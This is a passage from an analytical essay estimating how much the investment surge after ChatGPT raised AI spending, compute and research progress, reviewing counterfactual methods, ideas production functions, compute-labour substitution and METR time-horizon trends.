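Even if training compute kept growing at its old rate, that would not prove that the surge had no effect, because keeping up that rate became very expensive. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, or 150-fold over four years. At that rate, if a training run cost $50 million in late 2022, its counterpart in late 2026 would cost $7.5 billion. In a 2022 analysis cited by Sevilla and colleagues, Lohn and Musser concluded that growth in training compute was unsustainable because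 of costs, chip supply and engineering difficulties, and that a slowdown might already have begun. If they were right, the money that followed ChatGPT may have prevented a slowdown, raising training compute well above what it would otherwise have been.

However, the large technology companies could have paid for some of this growth without a surge. At the same growth rate, the cost of a training run would have risen from $50 million to more than $1 billion only in 2025, and Microsoft and Alphabet each already spent around $30 billion on capital expenditure in 2022. The surge probably mattered more to training runs after 2025 than to earlier ones, and more to independent laboratories than to Google.

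Laboratories can also keep the trend going by concentrating on fewer, larger runs. Epoch AI estimated that they could sustain fivefold annual growth for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their computing power, even if the total grew more slowly. They can also train for longer. According to Epoch, training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year. The computing power of single sites has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so a run that fills the largest site can grow about 4.6-fold. But Epoch expects training times to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. The size of the biggest run is therefore a poor measure of total research computing power, and it could keep growing for some time after growth in the total had slowed.

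### The break in the early 2010s

Training compute began growing faster around 2010, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became popular. Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to the pace at which chips improved, and about every six months afterwards. The growth rate rose almost fourfold and stayed high for the next twelve years. The uncertainty ranges, 17 to 29 months before 2010 and 4 to 9 months after, don't overlap, even though only 19 of the systems date from before 2010.

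In the model, this corresponds to inputs growing at g′ instead of g. The same data may also show a jump in level. From late 2015, a few companies trained models such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with about 100 times as much computing power as other models of the time. Training compute for these large models then doubled only every ten months or so. Sevilla and colleagues are unsure whether these models form a separate trend. They chose which systems to include by intuition and found a statistical rule for the choice afterwards.

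Growth in computing power was much easier to speed up in 2010 than in 2022. In 2010 researchers were using little computing power, and cloud companies could rent them more almost immediately. A leading laboratory in 2023 needed tens of thousands of chips that Nvidia had not yet made and buildings that had not been built. The same increase in enthusiasm would therefore have sped up growth less, and after a longer delay.

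The earlier break also can't be tied to any single advance, because Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump, and the growth rate is almost the same whether the new period starts in 2010 or 2012. Small samples had misled earlier researchers about later breaks. Amodei and Hernandez studied 15 systems and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had then stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues studied several times as many systems and found that training compute for models of ordinary size had grown at about the same rate throughout.

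## Estimating what would have happened without ChatGPT

Part of the rise in spending, staff and computing power since 2022 would have happened without ChatGPT. To estimate how much, analysts compare what happened with a substitute for the world without ChatGPT, such as the field's earlier growth, forecasts made in advance, market prices just before a release, or companies that AI affected less. These comparisons give an amount of extra spending, but an estimate of ChatGPT's effect also needs to include how much later another release would have set off a similar surge.

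### Extending the earlier trend

The simplest substitute is the trend line from the years before November 2022, with everything above it counted as the effect.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the simplest baseline, a flat one. It adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and treats the 2022 total of $155 billion as the AI sector's investment before the boom. In the paper's model, AI suddenly becomes more productive and companies then want more chips and data centres, so the size of the investment surge can be used to estimate the jump in productivity that would justify it. Using its projected spending for 2027, the paper estimates that productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7.

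They aim to forecast economic growth, and a rough baseline may be good enough for that. An estimate of extra spending depends much more on the baseline. The table compares the $755 billion forecast for 2026 with three scenarios for spending without ChatGPT, using the two growth rates fitted earlier to the cloud companies' spending.

| Growth without a surge | Spending in 2026 without a surge | Extra spending | Forecast as a multiple |
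|---|---|---|---|
| None | $155 billion | $600 billion | 4.9 |
| 21% a year | $332 billion | $423 billion | 2.3 |
| 32% a year | $471 billion | $284 billion | 1.6 |

Wachter and Wachter leave out ordinary growth because they expect it to matter little next to a boom. But growth of 21% a year would explain about 30% of the rise since 2022. They acknowledge an error in the other direction, since some of the $155 billion in their baseline paid for warehouses and offices. AI spending therefore started lower and has risen by a larger factor.

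A placebo test checks the method by applying it to a date when nothing comparable happened. Alphabet's capital expenditure grew by about 15% a year from 2015 to 2017. Its spending in 2018 was 65% above that trend, although no product like ChatGPT had appeared. A gap of that size for one company is therefore weak evidence of an effect from ChatGPT, though totals for several companies are steadier.

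Economists can also replace the line with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other series that together moved like the one being studied before the event. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses one to study whether ChatGPT changed the words people say aloud. For each word, the researchers combined other words whose use had followed the same path for six years, then used them to predict how the word's use would have changed without ChatGPT.

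Their method requires that nobody reacted to the event in advance, that the mix closely matched the earlier path over a long period, and that the event did not affect the series in the mix. AI funding meets these conditions less well than spoken words do. A mix of funding for biotechnology, financial software and other fields might match AI funding before 2022, but investors who moved money into AI took some of it from those fields. Nvidia was also already shipping the H100 before ChatGPT came out, so some buyers were expanding anyway.

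### Revisions to analysts' forecasts

Analysts who forecast a company's spending know about its plans and market, information that a fitted line doesn't include. If they made a forecast before an advance, the difference between that forecast and actual spending measures the change they did not expect.

Barron's (2026) tracked analysts' estimates for the same five companies over more than a decade. The average estimate for capital expenditure in fiscal 2027 had risen by 183%, compared with 33% for a typical revision over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Oracle's rose by 262%, Meta's by 162%, Amazon's by 147% and Microsoft's by 78%.

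Analysts usually start too low, and normal revisions raise their estimates by 33%. After adjusting for this, estimates ended up about 2.1 times as high as normal revisions would have made them (2.83 divided by 1.33). That figure weights every company equally, so Oracle counts as much as Amazon, which spends several times more.

The revisions measure surprise from all causes. Since the first estimates, analysts have learned about GPT-4, AI agents, the laboratories' fast-growing revenue and higher prices for some components. They also react to company announcements. Alphabet raised the upper end of its plan for 2026 from $190 billion to $205 billion, and analysts will have raised their figures partly for that reason. The revision then reflects Alphabet's decision but doesn't explain it.

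The starting point is also too late to measure ChatGPT's effect. Alphabet spent $31.5 billion in 2022, so an analyst who expected it to spend $82 billion in 2027 had probably already seen part of the surge. In that case, the $82 billion includes ChatGPT's early effect, and the 183% covers only what came later.

A better test would compare analysts' estimates for 2024 and 2025 from late November 2022 with their estimates from early March 2023, just before GPT-4. This would leave out most of the later surprises. The two sets of estimates might differ very little, because the large companies were slow to raise their budgets and analysts tend to follow the companies.

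### Event studies around releases

An event study compares prices or spending shortly before and after a known date. It works if nothing else that affects them tends to happen on the same dates. With many events, unrelated news should roughly cancel out.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The paper uses bonds because a share price mixes expectations about one company's profits with expectations about the whole economy.

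To test whether chance could explain the pattern, they compared the results with those from thousands of random draws of dates. They also dropped up to three events at a time and controlled for economic news. The fall in yields remained, and it was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the 2025 version of the study, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, yields moved in the same direction unusually often around releases, but the moves were not unusually large.

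The fall in yields is hard to interpret. If investors expect faster growth, they expect to be richer later and have less reason to save, so yields should rise. In the simplest model, the fall around the average release therefore means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or thought an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, had become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations in which growth expectations rose, for example if AI gains went to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. They write that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

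So the study is evidence that releases change what investors believe, which is an early step from a visible advance toward more inputs. It gives no figure for spending, and how those beliefs affect spending is unclear, because yields could fall whether investors became more or less hopeful about the economy. An average over 30 releases is also weak evidence about ChatGPT, which is only one of them.

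Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring spending in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models, to measure weekly growth in AI use. They then estimated how strongly each listed company's share price moved with that growth over 26 weeks, after allowing for the market as a whole, and called the result the company's exposure to AI.

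The study fixed each company's exposure at its level just before 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its programming tool Claude Code. It then compared spending in three quarters after the release with spending in the same quarters a year earlier. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher raised their capital expenditure by about 9.6% more. The difference for R&D spending was about 0.6%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

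The 9.6% may not be the investment that an AI release draws in, because exposure here means sensitivity to the growth of AI use. Investors could have given a company high exposure because it had already ordered large data centres, and its spending would then have risen even without a release. Borri and colleagues checked month by month that more exposed companies had not already been on a different path in their job postings, the paper's main subject, but for investment they compared only one pair of periods.

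The figure also measures only the difference between more and less exposed companies. If the release had led every company to spend 30% more, and more exposed companies to spend a further 9.6%, the estimate would still be 9.6%. It counts each of the 1,323 companies equally, although a few cloud companies make up most of the spending on AI. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which do much of the research, because they had no listed shares.

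### Comparing exposed and unexposed companies

The paper on Claude Code uses a form of *difference-in-differences*. The basic version takes two groups, one that an event affects strongly and one that it affects little:

effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the unexposed group)

The change in the unexposed group is an estimate of how the exposed group would have changed without ChatGPT. The method can therefore remove the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a rise in interest rates. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT did not affect the unexposed group.

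Several economists have used ChatGPT's release in this way. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. They measured the share of each start-up's tasks, just before the release, that generative AI could affect. A start-up with every task exposed cut its staff by 8% relative to one with no tasks exposed. The average start-up had 31% of its tasks exposed.

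*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compared industries and found about 20% more new companies in those with high exposure. In China, *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared areas of about 5 square kilometres within the same city. After ChatGPT came out, areas where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 gained about five more new companies a quarter than other areas. All the extra companies were small, and fewer large companies started up.

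These studies measure the use of AI. A customer-service start-up with many exposed tasks may use a chatbot to manage with fewer employees, but this use doesn't improve the next model. A start-up that designs AI chips could even be in the less exposed group, because a chatbot can do less of its engineers' work. Use does contribute to progress when customers' payments fund the laboratories, but none of these studies measures the laboratories' revenue.

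The funding results show how different the two questions are. Gupta and colleagues found that venture firms that had invested more in exposed markets made 7% more investments after the release, while their average first investment shrank by 12%. The total fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. Meanwhile, large sums were going into companies that build AI models. Investors can fund both cheaper start-ups that use AI and more expensive ones that develop it, but a comparison based on exposed tasks picks up only the start-ups that use it.

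Even with a good measure of inputs, the design would miss any effect common to both groups. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) compares companies founded by one person with companies founded by teams, and includes a term for each month that absorbs every shock common to both. If ChatGPT led to the same number of extra companies of each kind, that term would absorb the whole increase and the estimated effect would be zero. This isn't a problem for the study, which is about the balance between the two groups, but it means the same design couldn't be used to estimate the total input response.

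Reallocation causes a further problem, because investors can fund the exposed group with money they would otherwise have put into the unexposed group. Suppose AI start-ups would have raised $20 billion and other start-ups $80 billion, and ChatGPT leads investors to move $15 billion from the others to AI. AI funding rises by 75%, but funding for the comparison group falls by 19%, so a difference-in-differences in percentage terms puts the rise due to ChatGPT at 115%.

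The size of this error depends on how large AI is compared with other start-ups. In Carta's figures for early 2023, ChatGPT added about $530 million to AI companies' Series A funding if that funding would otherwise have fallen like everyone else's. Even if every extra dollar came from other start-ups, adding that money back to the comparison group lowers the estimate only to about $480 million, because AI was too small for the diverted money to explain much of the others' fall. By late 2024, when AI received about a third of venture funding, the same correction would have been much larger.

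Cai and colleagues' estimate has a similar problem with location. They multiply the difference between high-AI areas and other areas by the number of high-AI areas, and get about 51,000 extra companies a quarter, or 6% of all new companies in China. This counts a founder who registers in a technology district instead of the next neighbourhood as an extra company, although China has gained none. The effect largely disappeared when they replaced AI patents with other patents, and when they reassigned the high-AI label at random 100 times. Those tests make it less likely that the areas were different to begin with, but they don't rule out that founders just registered in a different area.

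Bena and colleagues found that the effect appeared in the first quarter of 2023 and then grew, which they take as a sign that generative AI led to new companies and did not just bring forward ones that people would have founded anyway. But if people founded companies in 2023 instead of 2025, the number of new companies would drop only in 2025, and the study's detailed records of individual companies end in 2024. The study also measured industries' exposure to generative AI from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, though its ranking of industries agrees fairly well with other measures.

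An unexposed group is hard to find for inputs to AI research because ChatGPT affected the whole field at once, including laboratories abroad. One could compare money for language models with money for self-driving cars, but investors and engineers can move between those two more easily than between AI and, say, restaurants, so reallocation would distort the comparison more.

### Interest rates, the venture slump and GPT-4

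ChatGPT came out while interest rates were rising. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 4% by the end of the year, and kept raising it in 2023. Higher rates make investors less willing to wait for distant profits, which hurts start-ups in particular. A trend line drawn through the earlier years of low rates therefore overestimates what investment would have been without ChatGPT, which makes ChatGPT's effect look too small. The large cloud companies were hurt less because they could pay for most of their building out of their own profits.

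The slump in venture funding biases a simple comparison the other way, because measuring from the bottom counts some of the recovery as an effect of AI. Bertamini and colleagues note that the recent rise in their European AI hiring index is partly a return to its level before 2021. Based on their yearly medians, the index in 2025 was 11.5 points above its 2021–2023 average but only 5.2 points above its 2018–2020 average. They also find that venture figures for EU member states have not rebounded above their 2021 level.

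Reporting the result from both starting points is better than choosing one. Comparing AI start-ups with others, as in the Carta example, removes the effect of the slump only if the slump would have hit AI companies as hard as the rest. That isn't certain, because investors already favoured AI in some years before ChatGPT.

GPT-4's effect is the hardest to separate from ChatGPT's, because OpenAI released GPT-4 104 days later, on 14 March 2023. Any rise in spending after that date could come from either release. In the 104 days between them, companies could do little more than announce plans, buy some chips and close a few funding rounds. The first quarter of 2023 is the best period for measuring ChatGPT's effect on venture funding, because 72 of its 90 days came before GPT-4, although investors had agreed to some of January's rounds before ChatGPT's release.

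Silicon Valley Bank, a major lender to start-ups, also collapsed on 10 March, four days before GPT-4 was released. Andrews and Farboodi mention this as a reason to use medians across events, which a single extreme event barely changes. This approach doesn't work for a study of ChatGPT alone, which has only one event.

### When the next trigger would have come

If another product would have set off the surge, the question becomes when. Andrews and Farboodi date the main releases of 2023, and their dates give these intervals:

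| Release | Date in 2023 | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 6 February | 68 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) and Claude (Anthropic) | 14 March | 104 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 11 July | 223 |
| Grok 1 (xAI) | 3 November | 338 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 (Google) | 6 December | 371 |

ChatGPT may have caused or hurried some of the releases in the table, so the table can't simply be read as a list of replacements. Google announced Bard on 6 February and opened it to the public in late March. Without ChatGPT, Google might have waited far longer.

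The models that companies had already built before November 2022 are better evidence. Google had presented LaMDA, the conversational model behind the first version of Bard, in 2021. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and chosen not to release it. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

This weakens Habryka's argument that nobody else could soon have built an equivalent, at least for Anthropic, which he had named as the exception. But it also shows that having a finished model doesn't by itself lead a company to release it. Google and Anthropic each kept a conversational model from the public for months, and they would have had less reason to release it if ChatGPT had not drawn so much attention. Their 2023 releases therefore probably came earlier than they would have without ChatGPT.

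Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 is the most plausible next trigger, because OpenAI already had the model and intended to sell it regardless. It is less clear how the public would have encountered it. OpenAI offered GPT-4 to ordinary users through ChatGPT, which by then had a huge audience. If OpenAI had released it only through its API, as it did with earlier models, developers would have been impressed, but most people might not have noticed for some time.

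The estimate depends on why we suppose ChatGPT didn't launch when it did. If OpenAI had decided to wait and launch its chatbot with GPT-4, the surge would have come about three and a half months later and might well have been larger. If OpenAI had never thought of offering a free chatbot, the surge would have been delayed until someone else offered one. I think the first scenario is closer to what people usually mean by "without ChatGPT". Neither scenario is suitable for estimating what RLHF contributed, because GPT-4 would also have been less usable without it.

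The estimate needs to account for more than the most likely date, because a small chance of a long delay raises the average delay considerably. Suppose there is an 80% chance that GPT-4 would have set off the surge on schedule and a 20% chance that the surge would have come two years late. The expected delay is then 7.5 months, more than twice the most likely delay, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the 20% chance of a two-year delay.

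### Combining the delay with the amount

Trend lines, forecast revisions and comparisons of companies measure actual spending against a world in which the surge never happened. Let r(t) be the size of that gap t months after ChatGPT, in logarithms, so that r = ln(1 + n). If another release would have set off the same surge D months later, spending in the counterfactual world would have been higher by r(t − D). What ChatGPT itself added is the difference:

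ChatGPT's effect at time t = r(t) − r(t − D)

Suppose, for illustration, that spending climbs steadily in logarithms for two years until it is double what it would have been without the surge, and then remains double. The delays in the table are the intervals to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro.

| Delay | Extra spending due to ChatGPT while the surge builds | After the later surge has finished |
|---|---|---|
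| 104 days | 10% | none |
| 223 days | 24% | none |
| 371 days | 42% | none |

If the surge would have come 104 days later without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT raised spending by about 10% from the fourth month to the end of the second year, and the difference fades within a few months after that. An estimate based only on the amount of spending would credit ChatGPT with a permanent 100% increase. Added up in logarithms, the effect equals a doubling of spending that lasts 3.4 months. In general, the total is the delay D times the final value of r.

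If the surge never levels off and spending keeps growing faster than before, the later trigger starts the same faster growth D months later. ChatGPT then raises inputs by a constant percentage for as long as the faster growth lasts. But the later trigger would also have produced the higher growth rate, which a lasting speedup requires in the small model.

Errors in r and in the delay multiply. The three baselines for the cloud companies give values of r between 0.47 and 1.58 in 2026, a factor of more than three. The delay could plausibly be 104 days or a year, which is another factor of more than three. The total effect is therefore uncertain by a factor of about twelve, without counting the uncertainty about how much of the money went into research.

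The formula also assumes that the later surge would have been just as large. If it had been only 90% as large in logarithms, for instance because some companies founded AI divisions in early 2023 that they would otherwise never have founded, spending in the example would stay about 7% higher than without ChatGPT. After a few years, this would outweigh the effect of the delay. An overhang has the opposite effect. If a later release had surprised people more and produced a surge 10% larger in logarithms, spending today would be about 7% lower than without ChatGPT.

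None of the methods measures this ratio, because there was only one surge. The best available evidence would be records of individual companies' decisions, such as board papers, hiring plans and investment memos from December 2022 to early March 2023. These could show which companies entered because of ChatGPT and whether they had already been considering it. Companies that entered only after GPT-4's release on 14 March, and gave it as the reason, would probably have entered without ChatGPT.

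## How far extra money, people and computing power raise the pace of progress

In the small model, how much the extra inputs after ChatGPT sped up AI progress depends on β, the elasticity of progress. A field with 1% more inputs at the same stage moves about β percent faster. The examples so far have used a β of 0.5 for convenience. Economists have tried to measure β, mostly for software, but their estimates are less certain than the data on spending.

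### The ideas production function

Economists describe how research turns into progress with an *ideas production function*. Charles Jones proposed the usual form in 1995 for the whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use it for software as well. In the notation of the small model it is

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−φ) · I^β

Here A is software efficiency. If a better training method needs half the computing power to reach the same test score, A has doubled. I is the research input and θ is a constant. As in the earlier equation for hardware, a positive φ means that ideas get harder to find. (Most papers write λ for β, and β for φ.)

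*GATE* uses 0.4 for β and 0.32 for φ in software. If a laboratory permanently doubles its inputs, its software improves 32% faster at first. Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a fifth, so the speedup fades. In the end the software is about 2.4 times as efficient as it would have been, and improves no faster than before.

The final gain depends on β/φ, which economists call the *returns to research*. With returns of 1, doubling the inputs eventually doubles efficiency. When we measure a lead in months, as in the small model, the result depends on β but not on φ.

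Most published estimates are of the returns, β/φ, and not of β itself. When inputs and efficiency both grow steadily, their growth rates are enough to estimate only this ratio, so a β of 0.2 fits as well as a β of 0.8 if φ changes in proportion. Estimating β and φ separately requires a sudden change in inputs, such as the surge after ChatGPT. But nobody outside the laboratories has a year-by-year measure of software efficiency precise enough to use the surge for this.

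The value of 0.4 is therefore a rough guess. GATE uses 0.14 for the same exponent elsewhere in its calibration. With 0.4, a lead that draws in no extra inputs halves in 15 months instead of 12. With 0.14, halving would take about three and a half years.

Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which also suggests a β well below 1. But when they fitted the equation to data, often no measure of inputs did significantly better than assuming inputs have no effect. One reason is that a single idea can produce more progress than years of ordinary work. For example, the chess program Stockfish improved gradually from 2013, then improved sharply in 2020 when its developers added neural networks.

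### Estimates for AI software

The simplest way to estimate the returns is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do this for the leading laboratories in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, and that research staff and computing power for experiments triple as well, so the returns are ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

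That result depends on the estimate of software progress, and the paper lists several others. The table changes only this estimate, the numerator, and keeps the paper's threefold growth of inputs.

| Growth of software efficiency a year | What the estimate covers | Implied returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5× | First stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
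| 3× | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5× | All stages | 1.1 |
| 10× | All stages | 2.1 |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Such estimates can depend heavily on the method. In the comments on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic of one analysis pointed out that its results ranged from about 1.2 to more than 10^16, depending on choices that should have mattered little.

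In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimate that after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give computing power two thirds of the weight, since it made up roughly that share of research spending, and get returns of about 0.95. When they count published papers as the input instead, their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all above 1, with wide ranges.

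Both measures leave out research done outside OpenAI, which uses ideas from universities. University inputs probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so the true growth of inputs was probably lower than measured and the returns higher. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, measuring effort by the number of researchers. In one of its examples, image recognition, the computing power needed to run a program of fixed quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

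A value near 1 is a reasonable middle estimate of the returns, but the data are consistent with anything from under a half to over two. This uncertainty is tolerable when estimating the lead that ChatGPT produced, because that estimate doesn't depend on the returns. It becomes crucial when AI systems do the research, since the returns then help determine whether progress is self-reinforcing.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

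After ChatGPT, computing power grew faster than staff. How much the extra chips helped depends on how well they can substitute for researchers, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for a shortage of researchers by running more experiments. If σ is zero, extra chips add nothing without more researchers to use them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated a σ of 2.58 from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and if the laboratories responded by using far more of it for each employee, the two are good substitutes.

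However, researchers need bigger experiments as models grow, because a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models as the input. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

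They had only 27 observations, and for many of these they had to guess wages from job advertisements. They also assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training did. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the statistical method would absorb the error, but a change in the ratio over the decade could badly distort the second estimate.

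The dispute matters less for the ChatGPT surge than the two results suggest. Suppose the surge doubled the computing power for research but raised the number of researchers by only 26%, as in the earlier example with a supply elasticity of 0.5. Computing power makes up two thirds of research spending and β is 0.4.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Extra research effort | Software progress at first |
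|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 74% | 25% faster |
| 1 | 71% | 24% faster |
| 0.5 | 67% | 23% faster |
| 0 | 26% | 10% faster |

The result changes much only when σ is close to zero. The dispute is about far larger changes. If a laboratory multiplied its research labour by a thousand, for instance by using AI researchers, while its computing power for experiments stayed the same, total research effort would rise by at most 50% if σ were 0.5, and about 170-fold if σ were 2.58.

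Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculated that with a σ of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A commenter objected that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson accepted this as a reason to expect a higher σ, but thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the leading models, the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's low estimate of σ.

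### Computing power and METR's time horizons

Software efficiency is only part of what people mean by progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a *time horizon* to measure what they can do. If an AI system succeeds half the time on software tasks that take skilled people an hour, its horizon is one hour. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect this trend to computing power. In their model the horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency grows according to the ideas production function, with the computing power used for experiments as the only input. Once efficiency grows steadily,

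growth of horizon = γ · (growth of training computing power + returns to research × growth of experimental computing power)

They estimate γ, the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training computing power, at about 0.45. If both kinds of computing power grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving it would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

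OpenAI projects that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. One forecast based on those projections has AI reaching a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person about a month. The forecast delay is seven years for completing such tasks with 80% reliability.

The model assumes that the horizon responds to computing power in the same proportion however large the models become, and that training and experiments grow together. It also assumes that only computing power limits software progress, so extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing.

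To check the first assumption, they compared larger and smaller models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which were trained the same way and differed only in scale. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They had to infer most of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't consider the test decisive.

The steady trends can't confirm the main claim, because any two quantities that grow at constant rates are proportional in this sense, and OpenAI's staff was growing too. The equation they chose assumes that computing power causes the growth. They relax this assumption in an appendix by adding human researchers, and find that halving the growth of computing power would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. That calculation appears to give labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill had given to computing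 power. With the weights swapped, the figure is about 47%.

The proportional result also holds only in the long run. If computing power began growing half as fast tomorrow, the gains from larger training runs would slow at once, but software would keep improving at close to its old rate for a while, so the horizon's growth would at first fall by only about a quarter. With a β of 0.4 and computing power that had been growing fourfold a year, software progress would take about a year and a half to get halfway to its new, slower rate. Faster growth of inputs after ChatGPT would likewise have taken years to show its full effect.

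The model would fail if AI systems took over enough research to loosen the limit on computing power, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, or if a new training method changed how much capability a given amount of computing power produces. Both may have happened since 2024.

### Whether progress sped up

Epoch AI's index of general capability combines many tests into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test, which allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same tests. The paper uses a single scale for simplicity, and its results agreed with experts' assessments of the models.

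The best score on this index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, or about 90% faster, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. METR's time horizons grew about 40% faster from October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That increase would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

The breaks came 17 and 23 months after ChatGPT's release, but neither series has a good baseline from before the release. Epoch AI's index goes back only to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns against relying on the index's values from before 2023, so most of the slow period falls after ChatGPT. METR's series starts in 2019, but its early data cover few models, with time horizons of seconds, and are weak evidence about the pace of later progress.

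Globaia reports that METR put the time horizon of AI models at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, up from two seconds in 2019, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. The two endpoints imply a doubling about every six months on average, which is consistent with a faster trend in recent years. But the latest horizons exceed the range METR can measure well, so they are a weak test of whether that trend has continued.

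According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organization also changed the statistical method behind its index in November 2026, so points on the old and new scales may not match.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume the same for software efficiency. If computing power grows four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year. That is close to the pace since April 2024 but about twice the pace before, so the slow period seems harder to explain than the fast one. The 6.5-point estimate may depend heavily on recent models, or the early values may understate how fast AI was improving. Either way, a 90% acceleration in the index is not firm evidence of a 90% acceleration in AI.

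### More inputs arriving late

The timing fits a delayed response to the surge. Nvidia's sales of AI chips rose sharply in 2023, and the largest new data centres opened in 2024, shortly before or after the breaks.

The size of the acceleration doesn't fit so well. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, for horizons to grow 40% faster, the logarithm of computing power must also grow 40% faster, so computing power would have to grow about 7.7-fold a year instead of 4.3-fold. Estimates of training compute show no clear change of that size. An increase from 4.3-fold to fivefold would make the horizon grow 10% faster, a quarter of the observed acceleration. Sixfold growth, the top of Epoch AI's range, would explain a little over half.

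A one-time jump in the number of chips could speed up progress briefly without a lasting change in growth, but Epoch AI's index rose faster for about two years, which is harder to explain this way. More inputs probably explain part of the acceleration. To explain all of it, they would have had to raise research effort much more than training compute suggests.

### Training models to reason

The breaks also roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers, so that they learn to work through many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. That was close to the break in METR's series but five months after the break in Epoch AI's index.

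Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models described those three best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The jump alone is a shift. The steeper line would be a speedup if it lasted, but a new method can also improve quickly because its budget starts small and can grow fast. If a laboratory increases its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold a year from a low base, that spending grows much faster than the total training budget until it makes up most of it, and then its growth has to slow.

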